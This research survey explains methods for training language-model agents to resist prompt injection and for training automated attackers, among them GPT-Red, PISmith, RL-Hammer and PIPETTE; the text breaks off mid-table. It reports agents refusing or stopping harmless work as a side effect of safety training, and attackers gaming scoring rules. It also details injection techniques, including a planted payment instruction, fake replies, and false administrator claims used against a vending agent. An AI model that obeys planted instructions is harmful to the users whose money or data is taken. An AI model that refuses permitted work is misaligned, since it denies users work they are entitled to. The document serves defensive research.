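The developer's rules, the manager's request and the text of every invoice reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software can put markers between these parts, but the markers are also tokens, and their effect on the model depends on training. Developers also train these models to follow instructions, so without further training, an instruction in an invoice can have the same effect as one from the manager.

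*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares planted instructions with older security flaws. Early telephone networks carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could play a 2,600 Hz tone into a payphone and make free calls. Databases had a similar weakness when programs pasted a customer's text into a command. Engineers fixed both by sending commands and data separately. A language model can't fully separate the two, because it has to read the request and the invoices together to write the summary.

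The agent's software labels each piece of text with its source, and training teaches the model to treat the sources differently. StruQ uses reserved tokens as labels and deletes any copies of them from incoming documents so an attacker can't forge a label. All the methods for agents described below assume the software knows which sources to trust.

### Which instruction should win

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares an ordinary language model to an operating system that gives every program full privileges. It proposes ranking the sources of instructions and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's current order, which ranks the model's provider first, followed by the application's developer, the user, and anything that a tool returns, such as an invoice.

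They define the correct response by narrowing down the possibilities. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the i-th source, starting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does.

If the developer's rules forbid payments that the manager hasn't approved, no response can obey both the rules and the invoice, so the agent ignores the invoice's instruction. Without such a rule, the agent can write the summary and also send the money. The two instructions are then compatible, and the formula, read literally, would allow the payment. One fix is to treat unrelated requests as conflicts too, as the original hierarchy training did, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). StruQ and its successors use a stricter rule, under which the model never obeys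 anything labelled as data.

Invoices also show why the correct response can be hard to specify. Every invoice contains a request for payment, and a good summary should report the amount. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aims: leaving the planted text out of the task, using it as information without obeying it, and obeying it only if it fits what the user wants. They designed their training data for the first aim and consider the third an open problem. If the manager had asked the agent to pay the invoices, the agent would have to use the bank details in them, so an attacker could succeed by supplying a false account number, without planting any instruction.

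### Imitating the clean response

StruQ trains a model to respond to an attacked input as if the attack were absent. Developers take an ordinary example, such as a request with some invoices and a good summary, and insert an instruction from an unrelated example into the invoices. The target is still the original summary. If x is the attacked input and y⁺ the clean response, the loss is

−log π(y⁺ | x),

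where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after input x. Training updates all the model's weights to make the clean response more likely.

Developers leave half the training examples unaltered to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In the other half, they plant an instruction only where the example includes data to read, such as a document. In about half of those cases, they put a fake reply before the planted instruction, as though the model had already finished the manager's task and a new one had begun. The attacks are static, so they take almost no work to create.

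The researchers tested StruQ on 208 requests, with planted text that told the model to print a particular word. With Llama-7B, a small open model, the success rate of the fake-reply attack fell from 96% to 0%, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. An attack that used another language model to tailor the planted text to each request still succeeded on 9% of requests, down from 97%, and on 36% with Mistral-7B, another small model. A white-box search that used the model's gradients succeeded on more than half of requests with both models. In 68% of the tailored attacks, the planted text was closely related to the user's request, whereas the training attacks came from unrelated tasks. Likewise, a line that presents the payment as part of processing the invoices should be harder for the model to ignore than an abrupt command.

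### Preferring the clean response to the hijacked one

Imitation doesn't show the model which response to avoid. *SecAlign* (2024) adds this by pairing the clean response y⁺ with a hijacked response y⁻, here one that sends the payment. It uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the clean response gains probability relative to the reference and the hijacked one loses it. β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

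Suppose the original model gives the summary a log-probability of −60 and the payment −40, so it strongly favours the payment. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. Training then changes the log-probabilities to −50 and −90. With β = 0.1, the expression becomes 0.1 × (10 + 50) = 6 and the loss falls to 0.002, so this example has almost no further effect on the model.

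Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign could make an agent much less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools for tasks such as banking and office work, the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, completed without an attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. This was partly because SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an ordinary conversation is often the user's own. When a user asked an agent trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the agent returned an empty response.

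Meta-SecAlign places about half the planted instructions at the start of the data. It also replaces the old target responses with the model's own, generated by running the legitimate task and the planted task separately. AgentDojo utility was 15.5% with only the new responses and 84.5% with both changes. Only this Llama model, which had often failed to make valid tool calls, exceeded its original utility of 59.8%. For Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

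Against fixed attacks on AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign reduced how often Llama carried out the attacker's task from 14.7% to 1.9%. On WASP, a test of web browsing, that rate fell from 2.4% to zero, while success on tasks without attacks fell from 62.2% to 59.5%. The model also became better at rephrasing commands without carrying them out, succeeding 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. But the gradient search still worked on 47.1% of cases in a separate text test. The training attacks were again static, which leaves the model vulnerable to adaptive attackers.

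### Rewarding the outcome of the task

Reinforcement learning also trains agents in simulations, but the developer supplies a rule for scoring the agent's attempts instead of writing a perfect response. The rule therefore has to describe what the manager wants. The table gives three possible rules.

| What the agent does | Reward for resistance only | Reward for finishing safely | Same, with a large penalty |
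|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the invoice and sends the payment | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Stops work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the instruction and finishes the summary | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an agent that keeps working resists the planted instruction 90% of the time and writes a good summary in 80% of those cases. If it earns 1 point for resisting, whether or not it writes a good summary, it averages 0.9 by working and 1 by stopping, so training teaches it to stop. If it earns the point only when it also writes a good summary, it averages 0.72 by working and 0 by stopping.

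A wrongful payment is worse than an unfinished summary, so a company might want to penalise it. With a penalty of 10, working earns the agent 0.72 − 1 = −0.28 on average, so stopping becomes the better choice again. At this level of skill, any penalty above 7.2 has that effect. The company may want a cautious agent for large payments, but setting a heavy penalty too early could train the agent to give up before it learns to do the job safely.

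Experiments by Guo and colleagues at OpenAI show the same problem. They trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts, such as a system message that forbids revealing a PIN and a user who tries to obtain it. A second model, which stayed fixed during training, wrote each attack, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program then scored GPT-5-Mini's response. To discourage blanket refusal, the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these counted as a failure.

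Without the harmless lookalikes, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model became less useful: its score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on conversations about sensitive subjects fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward based only on whether it resisted planted instructions. Half the training examples contained no attack, and on those they penalised changes from the original model's behaviour. Benign utility on AgentDojo still fell from 92.8% to 82.5%. This fits the table, although learning to stop may not explain all of the loss.

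### Scoring each token against a clean copy

An agent might write a perfect summary and then send the payment. A single score for the whole response penalises the good part along with the bad. SecOPD avoids this by scoring every token with a frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, in four steps:

1. The model in training, called the student, reads the invoices with the planted instruction and writes a response.
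2. The teacher reads the same invoices without the planted instruction.
3. For each token of the student's response, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write that token at that point.
4. Training makes the tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student more common, and the others rarer.

The score for token zₜ is

Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input, earlier tokens) − log π(zₜ | attacked input, earlier tokens).

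If the student gives a word in the summary a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +0.18. If the student gives the token that starts the payment a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is −5.99. The teacher may be easy to hijack, but that doesn't affect the scores because its input never contains the attack. It can be used only in training, because there the developers planted the instruction themselves and know what the clean invoice looked like.

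Peng and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3.6-27B. The first column of results covers 1,024 text tasks under PISmith, an adaptive attack that trains a new attacker model against each defence. An attack succeeds if any of ten attempts works. The other columns cover AgentDojo.

| Training | Attacked text tasks, 10 attempts | Attacked agent tasks, fixed attack | Benign utility, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
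| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, resistance only | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

Reinforcement learning scores best against the fixed attack, but SecOPD resists the adaptive one far better and keeps most of the agent's usefulness. The SecOPD model averaged 88.1% on seven ordinary benchmarks, the same as the original model, but it failed some mathematics problems that the original solved. Of 46 such failures, only four came from bad reasoning. In 20 others, the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer.

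Because the student copies a teacher that never saw the attack, it also learns not to mention the attack, even in its reasoning. The manager gets a clean summary but no warning that someone tampered with an invoice. Peng and colleagues point out that this could weaken monitoring systems that look for signs of an attack in the model's reasoning.

### Better preference training

SecOPD mostly failed against a longer attack. In their SecPO paper, Chen and colleagues used a search that repeatedly rewrites the planted text, with up to 800 attempts per case. It succeeded on 86.7% of text tasks against SecOPD and 93.7% against Meta-SecAlign. The number of attempts greatly affects the results of such tests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 10% of the time with ten attempts and almost always with 800.

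SecPO addresses two weaknesses of Meta-SecAlign. One is that the DPO loss measures progress against the original, undefended model when its input contains the attack. SecPO gives this reference model the clean input instead. Suppose that with clean invoices the original model gives the summary a log-probability of −30 and the payment −200. The training in the earlier example brought these values to −50 and −90, so the expression in brackets is now 0.1 × (−20 − 110) = −13. The loss is 13 instead of 0.002, so training continues to lower the payment's probability.

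The other weakness is that the attacks are fixed. For each training example, SecPO instead has a language model propose eight versions of the planted instruction, tests them on the current model, and uses the results to write eight more. After 30 rounds, it trains on the best of the 240 versions. Chen and colleagues ran this search while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B.

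With Meta-SecAlign's loss, training on the stronger attacks lowered the attack success rate on Qwen after 800 attempts from 93.7% to 60.9%. Changing the loss as well lowered it to 13.3%. Training on the new attacks also reduced SecOPD's rate from 86.7% to 34.4%. On 80 attacked AgentDojo tasks, the search succeeded on 65 with the original Qwen model, 63 with Meta-SecAlign and 7 with SecPO. Benign utility on AgentDojo was 90.7%, compared with 89.7% for the original model. Training used only general requests and documents, with no examples of agents using tools, so the protection carried over to a different kind of task.

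These gains are large. Meta-SecAlign's weak results are unlikely to come from an unfair comparison, because the lead author who reported them also led the work on Meta-SecAlign. But much the same group developed all these methods, so a test by outsiders would be valuable. Many of the attacks that still work present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so a manager who received a good summary might not notice the payment.

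### Results for commercial models

Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions and reported its own results in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated conversations with many tools and kinds of private information, then used automated attacks to find planted texts that worked. To get correct responses, they reminded the model not to reveal private data and kept the responses in which it did only what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini to give these responses without the reminder, and added reinforcement learning.

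The table shows how often the best planted text from each attack made the model leak a passport number. The email tool appeared in training and the calendar tool did not. Each attack could query the model repeatedly while generating the text.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Queries to Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Tree search (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,160 |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 1,560 |
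| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 |
| Calendar | Tree search (TAP) | 100% | 94.6% | 2,160 |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 12,480 |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% | No success |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. This is a drop of 47 percentage points, or slightly more than half, though Shi and colleagues call it a reduction of about 47%. The improvement was largest against beam search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens, and smallest against the plain-language tree search on the unfamiliar tool. Training may not explain the whole difference, since Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model than 2.0. A static test would have made the improvement look larger, because the success rate of 1,799 prompts that had worked against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%.

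In the hardest case, adding a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information protected the agent better than training did. With the warning, the tree search attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning is specific to this attack, and it could stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to. Google found no noticeable loss of general ability from the training and cites Gemini 2.5's high score on a public chatbot leaderboard, although that score doesn't isolate the training's effect.

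Newer Gemini models resist planted instructions better in some settings. The Meta-SecAlign paper reports that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 27.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. On text tasks with planted instructions, the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was still 74.6%.

OpenAI tested its hardened GPT-5-Mini with 127 paid workers, who could keep refining their attacks and shared a bounty for success, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and the hardened one on 11.7%, with an average of 52. When a second copy of the hardened model checked its responses, the rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks involved conflicts like the PIN example, so the results are weak evidence about agents that read invoices. On an internal set of fixed attacks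 against agents, Guo and colleagues report that the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100%. Ordinary answers got slightly worse, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%.

Anthropic has reported substantial progress in making its Claude models resistant to prompt injection, and outside researchers have tested some of them. The SecPO paper cites a test by DTaP-Bench's creators, in which 8.1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks on agents succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. On most of the same cases, Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 7.6% for their own hardened Qwen. The comparison is rough because each model ran in different agent software.

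Another test used 60 ordinary tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after reading new information. Claude Opus 5 completed 42, GPT-5.5 completed 50, and the original Qwen model completed 43. Much of Opus 5's shortfall came from refusing harmless tasks.

### Customer-service chatbots and needless refusals

In a customer-service chat, the attacker is often the user, who may try to talk the chatbot into helping with something harmful. Researchers call this a jailbreak. The methods for indirect prompt injection don't cover this case because they assume the user is honest. Developers instead collect harmful requests, disguise them in various ways, and train the model to refuse or give a safe answer.

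Chen and colleagues say the fastest gradient-based searches for the most effective wording take about one minute of GPU time per example. Attacking each of their 19,157 training examples once would therefore take about 13 days on a single GPU.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to change the numbers inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training can alter embeddings directly with the gradient methods used for images. Shi and colleagues describe a method, introduced by Xhonneux and colleagues in 2024, that combines a loss on altered embeddings with a second loss on ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The resulting protection can carry over to attacks in real words. Latent adversarial training, introduced by Casper and colleagues the same year, instead alters the activations, the numbers that the model's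 inner layers compute from the embeddings. It is meant to protect against attacks that developers haven't seen, since it doesn't need an example of each one.

The altered numbers may not correspond to any sentence a customer could write, just as an unrestricted attack on a loan application can produce an impossible loan. They therefore have to be tested as training data for each use. Chen and colleagues tried altering embeddings to defend against prompt injection. This was faster than searching for words, but they did not find it effective.

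Training on harmful requests can also make a chatbot refuse legitimate ones that look similar. A customer who asks for the access code to their own parcel locker uses many of the same words as a thief would. Guo and colleagues' harmless lookalikes are a practical remedy, and safety still improved with them. When the researchers gave the hardened GPT-5-Mini written safety rules, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while helpfulness stayed about the same or improved. A company can build similar pairs from its own records by matching each forbidden request with a permitted one in nearly the same words.

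## Using trained attackers to generate the training attacks

An agent learns to ignore planted instructions by training on ones that still fool it, and these become harder to find as the agent improves. Some developers therefore train a second language model, called the attacker, to write such instructions. OpenAI did this on a large scale to harden its GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026.

### Why people can't supply enough attacks

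Human red-teaming is slow. Workers OpenAI paid to attack GPT-5-Mini made about 91 attempts for each task they broke, and about 440 against the hardened version. Training can require thousands of successful attacks, and each one costs more as the model improves.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of its trained attacker, adds that these exercises take so long to design that new failures are slow to reach training. People also try too few kinds of attack. *GPT-Red*, the research paper on the same attacker by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), warns that a model trained on a small collection of attacks soon learns their particular patterns and remains vulnerable to others. Paying red-teamers for success can reduce the variety further, because someone with one reliable trick has little reason to look for another. This seems to have happened in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment.

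Automated searches, which rewrite a planted text until the attack works, can need hundreds of queries for a single task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as useful for testing a finished agent but impractical for producing thousands of training examples. A trained attacker spreads this work over many tasks, because what it learns on one helps it write attacks for the next.

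### Rewarding an attacker for success

Suppose the attacker's goal is to make the office manager's agent send €4,800 while it summarises the invoices. The attacker writes several candidate texts. A program inserts each one into an invoice, runs the agent, and gives a reward of 1 if the payment goes out and 0 if it doesn't.

Many of these systems use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each candidate with the others for the same task. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, give the score, called the advantage, as

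Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the candidate's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)

If two of eight candidates succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes texts like the two successes more likely and texts like the six failures less likely. Rarer successes score higher, so if only one candidate in eight works, it scores +2.65.

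If all eight candidates fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that task. This happens often against a well-defended agent. If each candidate has a 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

Training on the few successes also makes the attacker's texts more alike, so it explores less and may never find a better approach. Yin and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same ones. Their attacker, PISmith, gets a bonus for variety when entropy falls below a limit, and the bonus grows as successes become rarer. PISmith also multiplies the scores of successful attacks by up to five when the average reward is below a threshold. If that threshold were 0.25 and one candidate in eight worked,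 the multiplier would be 3, so the success would score +7.94 instead of +2.65, and the failures would keep their usual score.

Giving the attacker partial credit for near-misses would provide more feedback, but it is hard to do sensibly. *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that a text can make an agent more willing to comply without leading it to the tool call the attacker wants. For example, if an agent seems ready to pay but enters the wrong account number, the attack has failed.

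An earlier attacker, RL-Hammer, deals with the rarity of successful attacks by training against an undefended model and a defended one together. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it, reports attack success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Another trained attacker, described in *Learning to Inject*, succeeded 21.88% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, where fixed templates failed outright. PISmith has only 4 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues trained it on 100 examples from a single question-answering collection before testing it on 13 benchmarks. Criminals can therefore train strong attackers, as can companies much smaller than OpenAI.

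### GPT-Red's training loop

RL-Hammer and PISmith train against models that stay fixed. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, learn at the same time. Applied to the invoices, the loop that Wallace and colleagues describe works like this:

1. A program selects a simulated task, such as summarising a folder of invoices, along with the files and one of several defenders.
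2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the text of one invoice, and gives the attacker a goal, such as triggering a payment. It also provides some context, usually including the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender and revises it. It can sometimes see everything the defender did in response. When the attacker submits its final version, the program discards the trial runs.
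4. Automatic checks, some of them by language models, decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the text into the invoice, and the defender continues its work from that point.
6. The program scores the two models separately. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the summary.
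7. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the loop begins again with another task.

Mądry and colleagues' formula describes the same contest, but here a trained model searches for the worst case. Their attack program started from scratch on every image, whereas GPT-Red keeps what it has learned.

Because the rewards are separate, a defender that stops working gets no reward even though the attack has failed, so training doesn't encourage it to give up.

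The validity checks keep the attacker within a realistic threat model. GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but it can't rewrite the user's standing instructions. Without this limit, it could earn rewards by altering things that no outsider could reach. Checks can also be wrong. In one case, the defender was told not to use special symbols, the attacker asked it to answer in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. A defender trained on these cases might learn to refuse requests to answer in Chinese.

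OpenAI made most of the scenarios by converting tasks it already used to train its models. The scenarios cover web browsing, email and calendars, programming, and other software tools, and some hide the attack in an image such as a scanned receipt. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against that model and earlier ones. Its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. It keeps GPT-Red inside the company.

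### Which parts of the method helped

Wallace and colleagues tested parts of the method in smaller experiments on direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each of the defender's responses than when it made the same number of independent queries, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

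They also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the defender most robust to attacks outside the training data. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, including early ones, so the attacker wasn't forgetting earlier attacks as it learned new ones. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to settle on one type of attack.

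A single defender was not enough even when it did learn. In early self-play runs, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of attacks. The researchers then trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each model's weaknesses.

### How GPT-Red performed as an attacker

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, and the target was GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

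Training explains only part of the difference. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did best, but repeated testing evidently helps any capable attacker. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The scenarios were fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure whether an attacker could find an unexpected way into a company's systems.

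In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, can talk to customers, set prices and order stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of it. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack included false information that made the message appear to come from an administrator. The test covered one agent in a friendly setting, but that agent's powers are much like those of a customer-service agent that can change orders and issue refunds.

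GPT-Red also attacked a programming agent on ten tasks that involved stealing data. It progressed about as quickly as GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks but kept succeeding on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled.

### What the figures for GPT-5.6 measure

OpenAI reports several very different results for the model it hardened. Most are for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of three versions according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

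| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeed |
| OpenAI's hardest direct benchmark | OpenAI | One-sixth as many failures as its best model from four months earlier |
| Indirect injections, competition scenarios | GPT-Red, allowed to query the model | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Human attacks from the competition | Human red-teamers | None succeed, after correction of one scoring error |
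| Held-out attacks, tasks and domains | Includes GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Model resists from just over 50% to 89% |

The 0.05% figure means about one direct attack in 2,000 worked. However, GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure mainly measures resistance to a familiar attacker. The sixfold improvement could be a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the success rate for "stronger" injections as about 3.8%. This is probably the result for indirect injections that Wallace and colleagues put at under 4%, and it is the most relevant figure for an agent that reads email. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. But the average would be the same if the model always failed in about one scenario in 26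 and never in the others. A company needs to know which pattern is closer to the model's behavior, because it could perhaps block a few known weak points, but not a small chance of failure everywhere. OpenAI tested the model without its products' other safeguards, and those should make real attacks harder.

The held-out results look much worse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some data sets and all the programming tasks that involve heavy tool use out of training. On these tests, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Scoring errors may explain some of the failures, and OpenAI deliberately made the test severe by choosing the strongest attacks. Even so, a company whose agent does unusual work has reason to give these results more weight than the 0.05%.

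Training greatly reduced at least one known weakness. An early version of GPT-Red found that models could be misled by text imitating their own private reasoning. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6's perfect result against human attacks is less informative, because people wrote those attacks for earlier models and didn't adapt them.

OpenAI says the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and says it also checked the model for needless refusals. All these results come from OpenAI, which built the attacker, trained the defender and designed most of the tests. The comparison between models also isn't a controlled experiment. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in more than its training against GPT-Red, and some predecessors had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

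### When a better attacker produces a weaker defender

To test whether an attacker that finds more working attacks also produces a stronger defender, He and colleagues ran two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They kept every attack that worked. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working attacks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and produced 7,132.

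The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, using reinforcement learning. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training: one static attack and two adaptive searches, each with up to about 250 attempts per task. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's task 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

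They repeated the comparison with Llama-8B, another small model, and with a simpler kind of training in which the defender imitates clean responses. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most effective attack succeeded on. The last column is for He and colleagues' own attacker.

| Defender and training | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
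| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four setups, but only one of the differences is large. That difference is 20 percentage points, between 19 failures in 40 (95% confidence interval about 33 to 62%) and 11 in 40 (about 16 to 43%). The interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 points, so it could just barely be due to chance.

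Both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise. If the 11 failures were all among the 19, one copy would have failed on eight tasks that the other handled, with none the other way round. Chance would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If the failures overlapped only as much as chance would predict, the split would be about 14 to 6, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Neither calculation allows for luck in training, which could make two copies differ even if they learned from the same attacks.

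The other setups add little evidence, because the collections differ by only one or two tasks in each, and one setup favors PISmith. If neither collection were better, PISmith's would still do worse in at least three of four setups about 31% of the time. With Llama-8B, the two collections were also almost the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more successful attacks don't guarantee a stronger defender, but only weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse for training than RL-Hammer's.

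The 40 tasks were also unusually hard. He and colleagues chose tasks on which static attacks had already fooled the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

### The same trick in new words

He and colleagues think that the attackers repeated themselves. An attacker that learns to present the user's task as already finished can use the same strategy on hundreds of tasks, changing only the names and the wording. Each success adds an example to the training set, but the defender may learn little from these examples after the first few dozen.

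RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage varied attacks, but they measure variety by differences in the text. Wen and colleagues found that attackers tend to exploit such rewards. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's attacker earned its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's bonus depends on how predictable the next word is and shrinks once attacks start to work.

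To measure variety in strategy, He and colleagues have a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. A program condenses these descriptions into 32 basic strategies and can represent an attack as a combination of several. Another language model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new attack, and the researchers convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1.

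They used this score to check whether each collection covered the strategies in the static attack from their tests. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. He and colleagues' own attacker reached about 0.60. The researchers have not checked the ratings against human judgement, so these scores are less reliable than the counts of hijacked tasks.

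### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built, gives its attacker an extra reward for a working attack that the known strategies don't explain:

r = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the score described above. A successful attack that uses only known strategies has an E of 1 and earns nothing extra. A successful attack that known strategies explain poorly, with an E of 0.25, earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, because otherwise the attacker could collect rewards for nonsense.

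PIPETTE calculates an advantage for each kind of reward, then adds them, giving the reward for new strategies half weight. Suppose again that two of eight attacks succeed, one familiar and the other with an E of 0.25. Both score +1.73 for success. For strategy, the new one scores +2.65 and the familiar one scores −0.38. The totals are 1.73 + 0.5 × 2.65 = 3.05 for the new attack and 1.73 − 0.5 × 0.38 = 1.54 for the familiar one. PIPETTE therefore still rewards familiar attacks that work, but it rewards new ones about twice as much.

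The program updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps, because with a fixed list the attacker could find one new trick and keep earning the reward for it. Older strategies stay on the list, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to them later.

Training on PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust defender in all four setups in the table above. But PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B, so the results can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A cleaner test would train defenders on equally large sets of attacks that differ only in how many strategies they use. He et al. do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker results.

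### PIPETTE under static and adaptive attack

The complete system also changes the defender's training by having the agent check, before each action, whether the material it has read contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request. The table compares the complete system with two earlier defences. The static column gives the average success rate of five ready-made attacks over 420 AgentDojo tasks, and the two search columns cover the 40 selected tasks.

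| Agent | Static attacks | Tree search | Genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
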